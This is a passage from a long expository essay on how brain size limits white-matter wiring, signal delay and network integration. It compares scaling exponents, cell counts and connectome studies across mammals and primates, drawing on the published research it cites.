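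With a fixed number of links per neuron and a fixed fiber diameter,

v = 0.6n + 0.4n·v^(1/3)

For every n, some value of v satisfies this equation, because v grows faster than its cube root. The equation therefore sets no upper limit on the number of neurons. With ten times the human number of neurons, the cortex would have about 16 times the volume and be 63 percent white matter. Distances, and therefore delays, would be 2.5 times longer.

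Now require the delay to stay constant as well. The fibers must thicken in proportion to their length, so their cross-section rises with v^(2/3) and the volume of each fiber with v:

v = 0.6n + 0.4n·v, which gives v = 0.6n/(1 − 0.4n)

At n = 2.5 the denominator reaches zero, so the required volume becomes infinite. Any space added to the brain would lengthen and thicken the fibers so much that they filled it, leaving none for gray matter. If each neuron must also contact a fixed fraction of all the others, the number of links rises with n² and the volume becomes infinite when 0.4n² = 1, at about 1.6 times the number of neurons in a human brain.

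The table gives the cortical volume needed in each case, with the human volume as 1.

| Neurons (human = 1) | Fixed links per neuron, fixed diameter | Fixed fraction contacted, fixed diameter | Fixed links per neuron, constant delay | Fixed fraction contacted, constant delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6 | impossible |
| 2.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 | impossible | impossible |
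| 10 | 16 | 262 | impossible | impossible |

The limit on the number of neurons comes from the requirement that delay stay constant. Maintaining a fixed fraction of contacts takes a lot of wiring but doesn't by itself impose a limit. If a brain could tolerate delays twice as long, the limit would rise fourfold, from 2.5 to ten times the human number of neurons. If delays could keep rising with the width of the brain, however slowly, there would be no limit. The number of neurons is therefore limited only if there is some maximum delay beyond which the brain can't do its work.

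Wen and Chklovskii's equations contain a limit of the same form. When they add gray matter to a network of long fibers, they can hold the delay T constant only if it is greater than √N/B, where N is the number of neurons and B is the speed a fiber gains per unit of diameter. The minimum delay is about 20 milliseconds for the human number of neurons and would be about 40 milliseconds for four times as many. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, so they can't show how close the human brain is to the limit.

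The illustration is also rough. If the human cortex starts with 48 percent white matter, the share Ardesch and colleagues measured in their scans, the ceiling at constant delay and fixed links per neuron falls from 2.5 to 2.1 times the human number of neurons. The version without a ceiling probably overestimates white matter volume. Up to ten times the human number of neurons, its white matter grows with about the 1.4 power of gray matter, faster than in most measurements of real brains.

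### Axon thickness and signal delay

In real brains, the average delay increases with brain size. Karbowski cites measurements of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibers that joins the two hemispheres, in six mammals whose brain volumes spanned almost three orders of magnitude. Average axon diameter increased only as the 0.066 power of gray matter volume. A brain with 1,000 times the gray matter would therefore have axons about 1.6 times as thick, but it would be ten times as wide if its shape stayed the same. Signals would take about six times as long, on average, to cross between the hemispheres.

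The average hides differences among the fibers. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most callosal axons have similar widths in different species, while a small number are much thicker in larger brains. Recordings from cats, monkeys and rabbits reflect this mixture, with some signals arriving much sooner than others even among neurons that connect the same two distant regions.

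Only a few fibers thicken because thick axons take up so much volume. Wen and Chklovskii assume that speed rises by about 5 meters per second for each micrometer of diameter. A signal would then take 20 milliseconds to travel 10 centimeters along an axon 1 micrometer thick, roughly the width that S. S.-H. Wang measured in the macaque corpus callosum, and 4 milliseconds along an axon 5 micrometers thick. But the thicker axon has 25 times the cross-section. If only 1 percent of a tract's fibers became ten times as thick, they would take up as much room as all the others. Widening every fiber enough to cancel the extra distance would produce the runaway volumes in the table.

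James Ringo and three colleagues conjectured in 1994 that the two hemispheres specialize because of this delay. If a task needs many exchanges between the hemispheres, the delays add up, so it may be quicker to complete the task within one hemisphere. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, a study of fibers in the mouse callosum, states that the thickening of a minority of axons does not make up for the extra crossing time in larger brains, and likewise suggests that this may have favored specialization. The explanation is plausible, but other pressures could also produce specialized hemispheres. For example, a larger cortex with more areas has more ways to divide up its work, whatever its delays.

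The study of axon diameters suggests that long conduction times could be useful in themselves. A range of delays could, for instance, help neurons compare events that happened at slightly different times. If so, a model that treats every added millisecond of delay as a disadvantage will place the limit too low.

de Lussanet makes a stronger claim, that adding more long-range connections to a large brain would reduce the efficiency of its information flow. He treats local and long-distance routes as resistors side by side, with resistance increasing with the length of the connection. In a large cerebrum, most information then takes the local routes, and the brain works more like a cluster of communicating local centers than a single processor. His equation has one free parameter and fits the relation between cerebral volume and cortical surface in 37 mammals better than a straight line on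 logarithmic axes does.

That fit concerns the brain's shape, and de Lussanet did not measure how much information flows along its fibers. He also assumes that axons thicken enough to keep transmission time about the same in brains of all sizes, but the callosal measurements show otherwise. The claim that more long-range connections would be harmful therefore depends on his assumptions about information flow, and the good fit does little to support it.

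### Noise, energy and heat

Thinner axons would allow more connections in the same volume, but noise limits how thin they can be. A neuron fires when channels in its membrane open and let charged atoms through, and each channel sometimes opens at random. One random opening makes little difference in a thick axon, but in a very thin one it can change the voltage enough to start an impulse that no other neuron caused. Simon Laughlin, who worked on this problem with Aldo Faisal, based his lower limit of 150 to 200 nanometers for axon diameter on this effect.

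It isn't clear how much thinner axons could be. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* gives a diameter of about 100 to 200 nanometers for most axons in different species, which is already at the lower limit. Wen and Chklovskii use a typical width of about 1 micrometer for long fibers, which would leave plenty of room to shrink. But thinner axons conduct signals more slowly, so saving space this way increases delay.

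Besides taking up more space, wider axons with thicker myelin use more energy even when they carry no signals, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*. Fast signaling across the brain therefore draws on the same limited supply of oxygen and glucose as everything else the brain does.

In gray matter, the synapses that excite other neurons use the most energy. Karbowski estimates that the whole cortex's resting energy use rises with the 0.8 power of gray matter volume. Twice the gray matter would need about 1.74 times the energy, or 13 percent less per gram. Since the number of synapses is proportional to volume, he infers that a smaller share of them must be active at any moment in a larger brain. From rat to human, the active share would fall by a factor of about 3.6. The calculation assumes that an active synapse uses the same amount of energy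 in every species, and Karbowski did not count active synapses directly.

Karbowski, in *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex*, argues that if axons are shorter, a signal must cross more synapses to reach a distant neuron. Synapses use a lot of energy, so a brain with longer fibers may use less energy than one with the shortest possible wiring, although it needs more white matter.

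Heat is a weaker constraint. Almost all the energy the brain uses ends up as heat. If heat output rises with the 0.8 power of volume and the outer surface with the two-thirds power, each doubling of brain volume adds only about 10 percent to the heat that must leave through each square centimeter of surface. Cooling may become harder by even less than this, because blood also carries heat away from the interior. This agrees with the high limit that Cochrane and colleagues calculated for heat and metabolism.

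### An optimum at twice the human volume

Hofman reports that Cochrane and colleagues modeled how much information a human-type brain could process per unit of time as its connections and signal speed changed, and found a peak at about twice the human volume. This is a different kind of result from the runaway volumes in the illustration, because brains above the optimum can still exist and work, although they process less information.

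A model produces such a peak only if it penalizes delay heavily. In the illustration with fixed links per neuron and a fixed fiber diameter, if ability is the number of neurons divided by the delay, a brain with twice the delay does half as much per neuron. At ten times the human number of neurons, ability would then be about four times the human level and still rising. If ability is instead the number of neurons divided by the square of the delay, it rises more and more slowly toward 2.5 times the human level but never falls. Ability peaks and then declines only if the penalty is stronger still.

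A strong penalty might be right for tasks that need many exchanges across the whole brain before an animal can respond, such as catching prey or avoiding a fall. It seems less suitable for solving a problem over several hours, where local circuits can do much of the computation and a few extra milliseconds matter little. An optimum at twice the human volume may therefore hold for only some kinds of processing.

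### What gets worse in larger brains

Karbowski's exponents give a rough idea of which quantities decline as brains get larger and which don't. The last column uses each exponent to show how the quantity changes with a tenfold increase in gray matter.

| Quantity | Exponent against gray matter volume | After a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cortical areas | 0.4 | 2.5 times as many |
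| Synapses per neuron | 0.1 | 1.3 times as many |
| Fraction of neurons that one neuron contacts | −0.8 | 16% of the earlier value |
| Probability of a direct link between two areas | −0.28 | 52% of the earlier value |
| Average delay between areas | 0.20 | 1.6 times as long |
| Share of synapses active at rest | −0.2 | 63% of the earlier value |

As brains get larger, contact between individual neurons declines the most. Delay and direct links between areas change much less, but enough to limit the growth of white matter. With the exponents for areas, links and delay, Karbowski's formula gives white matter growth as the 1.28 power of gray matter, well below the 2.1 power that constant links and constant delay would require.

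It is uncertain how much increasing brain size reduces direct links and how much it lengthens delays. The figures in the table assume that average fiber length rises with the 0.26 power of gray matter volume. Karbowski also considers an exponent of about 0.4, which would keep the probability of a direct link almost constant but make the average delay about 2.2 times as long after a tenfold increase in gray matter. Ardesch and colleagues found fewer direct links between regions in larger primate brains, which favors the lower exponent.

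Brain areas can have fewer direct links without becoming much more remote from each other. Karbowski calculates that the average path between areas is 1.89 steps in rats, 1.73 in cats and 2.01 in macaques. Areas can stay within about two steps of each other because each still links directly to several others, and modular wiring can help keep these routes short. Paths between individual neurons are longer, and Karbowski puts them at 10 or 11 steps in the limit of very large folded brains.

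The estimate for fiber length is based on four species, of which the macaque has the largest brain. Anatomists had measured the lengths directly only in the mouse, and Karbowski calculated the others from counts of connections. His estimate of the probability of a direct link in the human brain, 0.08 compared with 0.30 in the mouse, is therefore an extrapolation well beyond the brain sizes in his data.

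## White-matter volumes and cell counts across species

Hofman's and Karbowski's calculations both depend on how fast white matter increases with brain size, and small changes in that rate greatly change Hofman's predicted maximum. Anatomists measure it either by slicing preserved brains, tracing the border between gray and white matter and adding up the areas, or by dissolving the tissue and counting its cells. The exponents they report for white matter against gray mostly lie between 1.1 and 1.3. The spread comes partly from the choice of animals and partly from the statistics, and one group of researchers denies that a single exponent applies to all mammals.

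### Neocortex and cerebellum in 45 mammals

Bush and Allman (2003) compared 45 mammal species in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*. They found that white matter volume scaled with gray matter volume to the power of 1.28 in the neocortex and 1.13 in the cerebellum. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two exponents did not overlap.

The details are in Eliot Bush's doctoral thesis, *Evolution and Scaling in Mammalian Brains* (2004). The brains ranged from a mouse opossum's to a sea lion's and came from a collection at the University of Wisconsin. Technicians there had embedded them in celloidin, which hardens around tissue, and sliced them. Bush and Allman scanned at least 40 slices of each brain on an office scanner and marked the gray and white matter on a computer.

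Celloidin shrinks tissue to well under half its volume, and it can shrink gray and white matter by different amounts. In a capybara, gray matter shrank to 34 percent of its original volume and white matter to 41 percent. Photographs of the whole brains beside a ruler allowed a correction for overall shrinkage, but not for the difference between the tissues. Bush calculated that this difference could shift an exponent by up to 0.09 if it changed steadily with brain size, but he had no evidence that it did.

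Bush chose the cerebellum as a comparison because its white matter apparently contains no fibers linking one part of the cerebellar cortex to another. In his table, the ratio of white to gray matter volume in the neocortex rises from about 0.09 in the rat to 0.64 in the chimpanzee. In the cerebellum, it rises only from about 0.17 to 0.24. He reasoned that if white matter outgrew gray only because axons thicken in larger brains, the cerebellum should show the same effect as the neocortex. He concluded that neurons in a larger neocortex probably have more long-distance connections each.

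That conclusion is too strong. Bush assumes that a fixed number of connections per neuron would give an exponent of 1, which ignores fiber length. Zhang and Sejnowski's derivation gives about 1.23 without any extra connections, because fibers are longer in larger brains. Bush also treats gray-matter volume as if it were the number of neurons. But the comparison shows that white matter need not grow this much faster than gray matter in every part of a large brain, and it suggests that fibers between cortical areas contribute to the excess.

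### Correcting for shared ancestry

The thesis covers the same number of species as the 2003 paper but gives lower exponents, 1.20 for the neocortex (interval 1.09 to 1.31) and 1.03 for the cerebellum (interval 0.95 to 1.11). An ordinary regression on the volumes in the thesis gives about 1.28 and 1.12, almost exactly the 2003 values. The lower exponents therefore come from the analysis, mainly from a correction for shared ancestry. Bush also used a fitting method that gives outlying points less weight, which may explain a little of the difference.

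The correction, which the biologist Joseph Felsenstein introduced in 1985, uses differences between branches of the family tree as data points instead of individual species. The researcher calculates how far the two branches at each fork have diverged in gray matter and in white matter, then fits a line to the differences from all the forks. Each fork represents a separate stretch of evolution, so no change counts twice.

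The volumes that Ventura-Antunes and colleagues published for 15 species show how correcting for shared ancestry can lower an exponent. The five rodents give an exponent of 1.25, and the nine primates, together with a tree shrew (a small relative of primates), give 1.18. A single line through all 15 species has a slope of about 1.34, steeper than either group's own line, because the primates mostly have larger brains than the rodents and also have more white matter for a given amount of gray. The extra white matter could come from one change in one ancestor. An ordinary regression counts that change again in every descendant and treats it as an effect of size, whereas Felsenstein's method counts it once, where the two groups separate. If the larger-brained group had less white matter for a given amount of gray, the correction would raise the exponent instead.

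The confidence interval usually widens because related species provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated species. Two macaque species that separated recently share most of their evolutionary history, so measuring the second adds little information.

In *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*, Smaers, Schleicher and colleagues (2010) studied only anthropoids, using 18 species of monkeys and apes and excluding humans. For each species, they measured at least 20 slices from the left half of one animal's brain and inferred the volumes for both halves. After correcting for ancestry, they found that white-matter volume scaled with gray-matter volume to the power of 1.18, with an interval of 1.06 to 1.30.

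The correction made almost no difference here, since an ordinary regression on the published volumes also gives a slope of 1.18. The sample included only monkeys and apes, so it already excluded the differences between major groups that make the slope steeper in broader samples.

The interval is wide because the sample has only 18 species and they scatter around the line. The chimpanzee had 0.68 cubic centimeters of white matter for each cubic centimeter of gray. The gorilla had 0.47, although it had slightly more gray matter. With one animal per species, nobody can tell how much of that difference is due to species rather than individual variation.

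### Exponents on gray matter and on the whole brain

An exponent of 1.18 on gray-matter volume (G) is not directly comparable with Hofman's 1.241 on whole-brain volume (V). Multiplying 1.18 by the exponent that relates G to V converts it to an exponent on whole-brain volume. If white-matter volume (W) is proportional to G^1.18 and G to V^0.985, then W is proportional to V^(1.18 × 0.985), or about V^1.16.

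The conversion combines two samples, but it seems to work here. In Smaers and colleagues' data, regressing white-matter volume directly on whole-brain volume gives a slope of about 1.15.

The lower exponent raises the predicted peak in Hofman's model from 3,575 to about 9,000 cubic centimeters, more than six times the size of the human brain, if everything else is unchanged. Across the 95 percent interval, the predicted peak ranges from about 2,800 to about 70 million cubic centimeters, the volume of a large room.

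Hofman's value lies inside the interval, so these data don't refute it, but measurements from 18 monkeys and apes can't locate the peak even roughly.

Smaers and colleagues also found that the excess white matter is unevenly distributed. In the frontal lobe, the part of the cortex most associated with planning, white matter scales with the 1.33 power of the rest of the brain. In the other lobes, the exponent is 1.12, barely distinguishable from proportional growth. Hofman's model combines white matter from all lobes into one curve. If the frontal lobe continued to expand faster than the rest, that curve would steepen. A line fitted to living species would then underestimate white matter in very large brains, and correcting for this would bring the peak closer again.

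### Counting cells instead of measuring volume

These volumes don't give the number of neurons. In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a way to count them, the isotropic fractionator. The researcher cuts out a piece of brain and grinds it in a detergent solution that breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Nearly every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei is close to the number of cells. The researcher shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread (the "isotropic" part of the name), stains them with a fluorescent dye, counts those in a few small samples under a microscope and scales the count up to the full volume. A second stain, an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, shows what proportion of the cells are neurons.

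The method avoids a sampling problem with counting cells in slices, which is that cell density varies from place to place, so a few samples may not represent the whole. But it destroys the tissue's structure, so it can't show where any neuron was or what it connected to.

Gray-matter volume can be a poor guide to the number of neurons. One hemisphere of a capybara's cortex contains 16.9 cubic centimeters of gray matter and about 153 million neurons, while a bonnet macaque's contains 13.2 cubic centimeters and about 830 million. The capybara has less than a fifth as many neurons, despite having more gray matter, because rodent neurons become larger and more widely spaced as the cortex grows. Even closely related species can differ: a long-tailed macaque with the same volume of gray matter as the bonnet macaque had only about 401 million neurons. Some of that difference may be individual variation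 or error, since the spread between individual capuchin monkeys was more than half their average count.

In 2010, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted cells separately in primate gray and white matter. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues reused those counts and added the five rodent species. The rodent hemispheres had been in preservative for more than three years, too long for the antibody that identifies neurons to work. The team therefore took neuron numbers from an earlier study, mostly of the same animals, and used its own new counts for the cells in the white matter. The data include one hemisphere each from the agouti and the capybara, the largest of the five rodents.

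White matter contains few neurons. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues presume that most of its cells are oligodendrocytes, which wrap axons in myelin. Earlier work on the rat optic nerve suggested that the number of these cells is proportional to the total length of axon, and the researchers used this to make two further estimates:

1. Dividing white-matter volume by the number of its cells gives a value proportional to the average cross-section of an axon.
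2. The surface where white matter meets gray must have room for every axon that crosses it. Dividing its area by the average cross-section therefore gives a value proportional to the number of neurons that send axons through.

The 2010 study concluded from this reasoning that average axon thickness hardly changes across primates, while the share of connected neurons falls. The table compares the two groups using the exponents from the 2013 paper.

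| When cortical neurons double | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Gray-matter volume | 3.0 times | 1.9 times |
| White-matter volume | 4.0 times | 2.1 times |
| Average axon cross-section (inferred) | 1.25 times | about the same |
| Average fiber length (inferred) | 1.6 times | 1.15 times |
| Average signal travel time (inferred) | 1.5 times | 1.14 times |

White-matter volume increases with gray-matter volume at similar rates in rodents and primates, with exponents of 1.25 and 1.18 and overlapping intervals. It increases much faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates, with exponents of 2.01 and 1.08. A capybara has about 5.0 cubic centimeters of white matter in a hemisphere with 153 million cortical neurons, while a Goeldi's marmoset has 1.4 cubic centimeters in a hemisphere with 179 million. The exponents for gray-matter volume are similar because gray and white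 matter both expand quickly in rodents as neurons are added.

The amount of white matter needed to add neurons therefore depends on the kind of brain. Primates need only slightly more than twice the white matter for twice the neurons. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the white matter's computing capacity by dividing the number of connected neurons by the average travel time. With their exponents, each doubling of neurons raises capacity by about 57 percent in primates and 36 percent in rodents. These are diminishing returns, but nothing in the formula makes capacity level off or fall. However, the estimate leaves out all processing within gray matter, and its travel times come from the chain of inferences above.

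The primate line also covers a limited range of brain sizes. The largest primate in the sample is a baboon, whose two hemispheres together have about 100 cubic centimeters of cortical gray and white matter. The researchers left out humans because the necessary white-matter measurements were missing, so the line provides little evidence about brains much larger than ours.

### One law or several

Zhang and Sejnowski's 59 species lie very close to one line, but this doesn't rule out differences between groups that would challenge the law. Cerebral volume in their sample varies more than 200,000-fold, and a twofold difference between groups hardly shows on a logarithmic graph of that range. In the data of Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, a capybara has 0.30 cubic centimeters of white matter per cubic centimeter of gray, while a capuchin monkey with a somewhat smaller cortex has 0.61.

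The koala and the titi monkey show a similar contrast. *Description of the koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) brain based on magnetic resonance images* reports 1.5 cubic centimeters of cerebral white matter, 9.5 percent of the brain. In Bush's tables, a titi monkey with a smaller brain has 1.9 cubic centimeters, or 16 percent, although the two studies may have drawn the tissue's boundaries differently. A trend line that summarizes mammals as a whole can still be wrong for extrapolating within a particular lineage.

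In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019), Bruno Mota and colleagues compared several groups of mammals and rejected a single law for all of them. They also concluded that white-matter volume is not what it would be if brains minimized their wiring. They propose that the ratio of white to gray matter follows from the way the cortex folds, so it can be predicted from total cortical volume and cortical thickness, whatever the number of neurons.

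This proposal builds on an earlier law of folding, which Wang, Leiberg and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-evolutionary evidence for a universal fractal primate brain shape*, write as A·√T = k·E^(5/4). A is the full surface of the cortex, including the parts hidden in folds, E is the exposed surface, T is the average thickness and k is nearly constant across species. With C for gray and white matter together, the link to white matter can be reconstructed in three steps:

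1. Gray-matter volume G is roughly A × T, so A·√T equals G/√T.
2. If the outline of the cortex keeps its shape, E is proportional to C^(2/3).
3. Substituting both into the law makes G/√T proportional to C^(5/6).

Suppose thickness stays the same and total cortical volume doubles. A calculation that doesn't involve connections shows that gray matter then grows only 1.78 times, so a cortex that was 40 percent white matter becomes about 47 percent.

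The 15 species above allow a rough check of the reconstruction, using the rate at which thickness increases in each group. When cortical volume doubles, the reconstruction predicts that gray matter in rodents increases by a factor of 1.95, which matches the measured trend. In primates it predicts a factor of 1.85, compared with a measured 1.92, so it somewhat overestimates their white matter. This sample is too small to show whether the reconstruction is accurate, and Mota and colleagues used a larger one.

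Wang and colleagues offer more support for the folding law itself. They used a computer to erase folds below a chosen size from the brain surfaces of 11 primate species, and the surfaces still fit the law as they became smoother. The law also fits more than 70 other mammal species.

If Mota and colleagues are right, a rising share of white matter does not necessarily mean that larger brains require proportionally more wiring to integrate their neurons. It could be a by-product of how a large, thin sheet folds. Hofman's exponent would still describe living primates, but it would no longer measure how much white matter they need to keep their neurons connected. In the folding formula, gray matter keeps increasing with cortical volume and never reaches a maximum. The formula does not cover the tissue beneath the cortex.

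Defenders of wiring models can answer that connections may cause the folding. Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *How the Cortex Gets Its Folds*, had themselves proposed a model in which connectivity drives folding from the inside. According to Hofman, tension along fiber bundles in the white matter pulls the surface inward. Cortical thickness, which the 2019 rule takes as given, may also depend on wiring. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues attribute thickness partly to the share of neurons that send axons into the white matter and to the thickness of those axons. A formula that leaves out connections can therefore predict the volumes even if connections helped produce them.

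The finding that brains don't minimize their wiring also weakens the case for a size limit less than it may seem to. Wen and Chklovskii's model allows longer routes in exchange for speed, so it doesn't predict the least possible wire. Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain, whatever made the white matter expand.

That last point seems the hardest to dispute, but it supports a limit based on delay more than Hofman's limit based on volume. If folding sets the proportions of the cortex, white matter's share is a poor measure of delay, and extrapolating from it won't reliably predict where integration would fail.

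### Speed, traffic and function

A cubic centimeter of white matter could hold many thin, slow axons or far fewer thick, fast ones. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues calculated signal travel times from estimates of average axon length and thickness, without timing any signals. These averages don't describe the few very thick axons, which may matter most when an animal has to react quickly.

Volumes and cell counts do not measure how much information a pathway carries. Two tracts of the same size may fire at very different rates, and many of the signals in one of them may be redundant. Neither firing rates nor redundancy can be measured in a preserved brain. White matter could therefore double between two species while the information passing between distant regions rises by much more, or hardly at all.

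Inferring function from white-matter volume is even harder. Smaers and colleagues found that species with more frontal white matter than expected also tend to have larger basal ganglia, and they place frontal white matter "at the heart of increased structural connectivity" and higher cognitive capacities. That association comes from ten species, and its 95 percent interval just includes zero. The study measured only volumes and did not trace fibers or test behavior. Even a precise volume would not show whether the fibers mostly link neighboring regions or distant ones.

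## Modular networks and what brain imaging shows of them

The main counterargument to a size limit is that a brain does not need direct connections between all its neurons. Each neuron in a larger brain contacts a smaller fraction of the others, but a few long white matter fibers can keep the routes between neurons short if they connect the right regions.

### Short paths with few links

A network could have 100 units in ten groups of ten, with each unit linked to the other nine in its group and one link joining each pair of groups. Each group is a module, because its members connect more densely with each other than with the rest of the network. The network has 495 two-way links, a tenth of the 4,950 needed to link every pair of units directly. Its path length, the average number of steps in the shortest route between two units, is still only 2.6. Most routes between groups take three steps: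 to the unit with the link to the other group, across that link, and on to the destination.

A hub is a unit with far more links than most. If 99 units each link only to one hub, 99 links put every unit within two steps of every other, but all messages between them must go through the hub. Hofman cites imaging studies that found a hub on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, toward the back of the brain, in humans, chimpanzees and macaques.

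A small-world network combines dense local links with short paths across the whole network. Suppose 1,000 units form a ring and each links to its ten nearest neighbors. The average path between two units is about 50 steps. Redirecting 50 of the 5,000 links to random units cuts that average to around ten and leaves 99 percent of the local links in place.

Bisection bandwidth is the total traffic a network can carry between its two halves when it is split where the connection between them is weakest. In the network of ten groups, 25 links cross from one set of five groups to the other, compared with 2,500 if every unit were linked to every other. Grouping the units therefore removes 99 percent of the capacity between the halves, and it also lengthens the average path from 1 step to 2.6.

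### Hofman's thousand links

Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others and that the average route between two modules has about two steps. His modules are small column-like circuits of neurons, each counted as a single unit.

His two figures fit together if the cortex has about a million modules. In an idealized random network, where each unit has k links to randomly chosen others, one step reaches k units, two steps reach about k², and so on. The path length in a network of N units is then roughly

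log N / log k

If each module has a thousand links, the estimated average path between two modules is 2 steps in a network of a million modules, about 2.3 in one of ten million, and 3 in one of a billion. The true averages in such a network are higher, about 2.4, 2.9 and 3.4, because some routes lead back to modules that others have already reached. In both sets of figures, a thousand times as many modules adds only one step.

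This calculation holds the number of links per module constant, which may be too pessimistic for brains in the size range of living primates. By Hofman's figures, the human cerebrum has three times as many processing units as a rhesus monkey's and six times as many myelinated axons. It therefore has twice as many axons per unit, though each unit would connect to a smaller fraction of the others. Hofman also worries about very large brains in which the number of units keeps rising while the number of connections doesn't. Path length would rise slowly even then, since the formula gives 3.5 steps for ten million modules with only a hundred links each.

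Piazza, Barabási and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Network Constraints Define the Lognormal Architecture of the Brain’s Connectome*, compared eight experimentally mapped connectomes and found that a lognormal distribution fit the number of links per unit. In this distribution, most units have a moderate number of links and some have many more. Random models did not fit, and neither did scale-free models, in which a very small number of units have enormous numbers of links. The lognormal distribution tends to make paths shorter than in a random network, because a step is more likely to land on a well-connected unit. Local clustering makes them longer, because a unit's neighbors mostly link to each other. For example, if only a hundred of each module's thousand links led to modules not already reached, a path across a network of a million modules would take about three steps instead of two.

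Counting steps also leaves out how long each one takes. A brain with ten times as many modules, packed equally densely, would be at least 2.2 times as wide. With 2.3 steps instead of 2, a signal would travel about 2.5 times as far. Most of the extra distance comes from the increase in step length, and better placement of the links can reduce that increase but not eliminate it.

### Traffic between modules

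Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020), in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, cite a theoretical prediction that the number of cortical modules should rise with the square root of the number of neurons. Under this rule, ten billion neurons would form 100,000 modules of 100,000 neurons each. If each neuron in a module sent only one long fiber, each to a different module, every module would have a direct link to every other. But each link would be a single fiber in each direction, so two modules could be directly connected and still exchange very little information.

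The number of cortical areas doesn't seem to follow the square-root rule closely. Changeux and colleagues report 129 areas per hemisphere in a recent macaque map and more than 180 in a human one, about 1.4 times as many. The human brain has at least 87 billion neurons and the macaque brain has 6.4 billion, so the rule would predict about 3.7 times as many areas. The two maps used different methods, which could account for some of the gap. If the gap is real, human areas are larger and fewer than the rule predicts, and more of the connections between neurons can stay within an area.

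Links between areas of the human cortex contain surprisingly few axons. In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) divided the cortex into 360 areas and used scans of 1,065 people to estimate a median of 6,200 axons between two areas in the same hemisphere and 1,300 between areas in opposite hemispheres. Brain scans give only relative connection strengths, so they converted these to axon counts using the corpus callosum, where anatomists have counted axons under the microscope. Its cross-section averaged 689 square millimeters, with about 370,000 axons per square millimeter, or roughly 260 million in total.

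By the same estimate, fewer than 22 percent of the cortex's pyramidal cells, the neurons that send out its long axons, project beyond their own area, and fewer than 11 percent reach past the neighboring area. Fibers that run all the way between the two classic language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, make up less than 3 percent of the axons in the tracts usually described as connecting them, even when the areas' borders are defined generously.

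Hofman cites an estimate that cortical axons can sustain at most about seven impulses per second on average. At that rate, the 260 million axons of the corpus callosum could carry about 1.8 billion impulses per second between the hemispheres. This is only a rough guide to the brain's bisection bandwidth, since other pathways also join the hemispheres and a different division of the brain might have a narrower connection. It also doesn't show whether the callosum is congested, because nobody knows how much the hemispheres would exchange if they had more fibers.

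The white matter doesn't have room for many more fibers. Rosen and Halgren calculated that the axons they counted already fill about 96 percent of it. They repeated the analysis with a different way of tracing the scans and got even lower medians, about 1,100 axons within a hemisphere and 130 between hemispheres. They trust their figures only to within a factor of ten. In *The highways and byways of the brain*, a commentary on this work, Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022) also emphasize how few fibers link most areas.

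### Fewer long links in larger primate brains

Most comparisons of whole networks between species use diffusion MRI. It measures the movement of water, which spreads more easily along nerve fibers than across them. Software follows the directions in which water spreads most easily through the white matter and draws streamlines, computed paths that represent bundles of fibers.

Ardesch and colleagues used this method on primates whose cerebral volumes ranged from 2.6 cubic centimeters in the Senegal galago to an average of 905 in humans. They list no diffusion scan for the gibbon, so the network results apparently come from 13 of their 14 species. They divided each hemisphere into 50 regions and counted two regions as linked if streamlines ran between them. They found a shift toward short connections as well as the fall in density (the share of possible links that exist). Connections shorter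 than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36 percent of all connections in the galago, 29 percent in the night monkey, 41 percent in chimpanzees and 60 percent in humans.

Ardesch and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement of links differed, as well as their number. They equalized the density of the networks and compared each one with randomly rewired versions of itself. Larger brains had longer paths relative to the rewired versions, so they were somewhat less integrated. They also had more clustering, meaning that a region's neighbors were more likely to link to each other. Brain size accounted for about half the variation between species in each measure.

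The corpus callosum showed the same trend, and its cross-section can be measured on an ordinary scan without tracing fibers. Galagos have 1 square centimeter of callosum for every 90 of cortical surface, chimpanzees have 1 for every 132, and humans have 1 for every 211. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* reported a similar lag in connections between the hemispheres among people with different brain sizes.

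The callosal trend suggests that integration would decline gradually as brains grew, with no sudden loss at the size Hofman gives as the maximum. Across the primates in Ardesch and colleagues' sample, callosal cross-section rises with the 0.88 power of cortical surface, and cortical surface with the 0.85 power of cerebral volume. If both trends continued, a brain 2.5 times the human size would have about twice the callosal cross-section of a human brain, and only 9 percent less per square centimeter of cortex. This extrapolation has the same weakness as Hofman's.

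### How white matter grows faster than gray and still falls behind

Ardesch and colleagues found that white-matter volume grows with the 1.10 power of gray-matter volume. This is compatible with their statement that white matter "does not keep pace" with the expanding cortex, because that statement concerns the cortex's surface area rather than its volume.

Cortical surface rises with the 0.78 power of white-matter volume, which is above the neutral two-thirds. White matter per square centimeter of cortex still roughly triples from the galago to humans, because cortical surface increases about 140 times and white matter about 450 times.

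White matter falls behind because distances increase more. The human cerebrum has about 350 times the volume of the galago's, so it is about seven times as wide. If fibers lengthen in proportion and stay equally thick, each square centimeter would need seven times as much white matter to keep the same number of long fibers. Humans have only about 3.2 times as much per square centimeter, enough for a little under half the fibers. Thicker axons would reduce the number further, and shorter routes would allow more.

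White matter can therefore take up a growing share of the brain while long-range connections become sparser. Zhang and Sejnowski's derivation leads to the same conclusion, because white matter would have to scale with gray matter with an exponent of about 1.23 to keep the long-fiber cross-section per unit of cortex constant, and 1.10 is below that.

### Modules and steps across mammals

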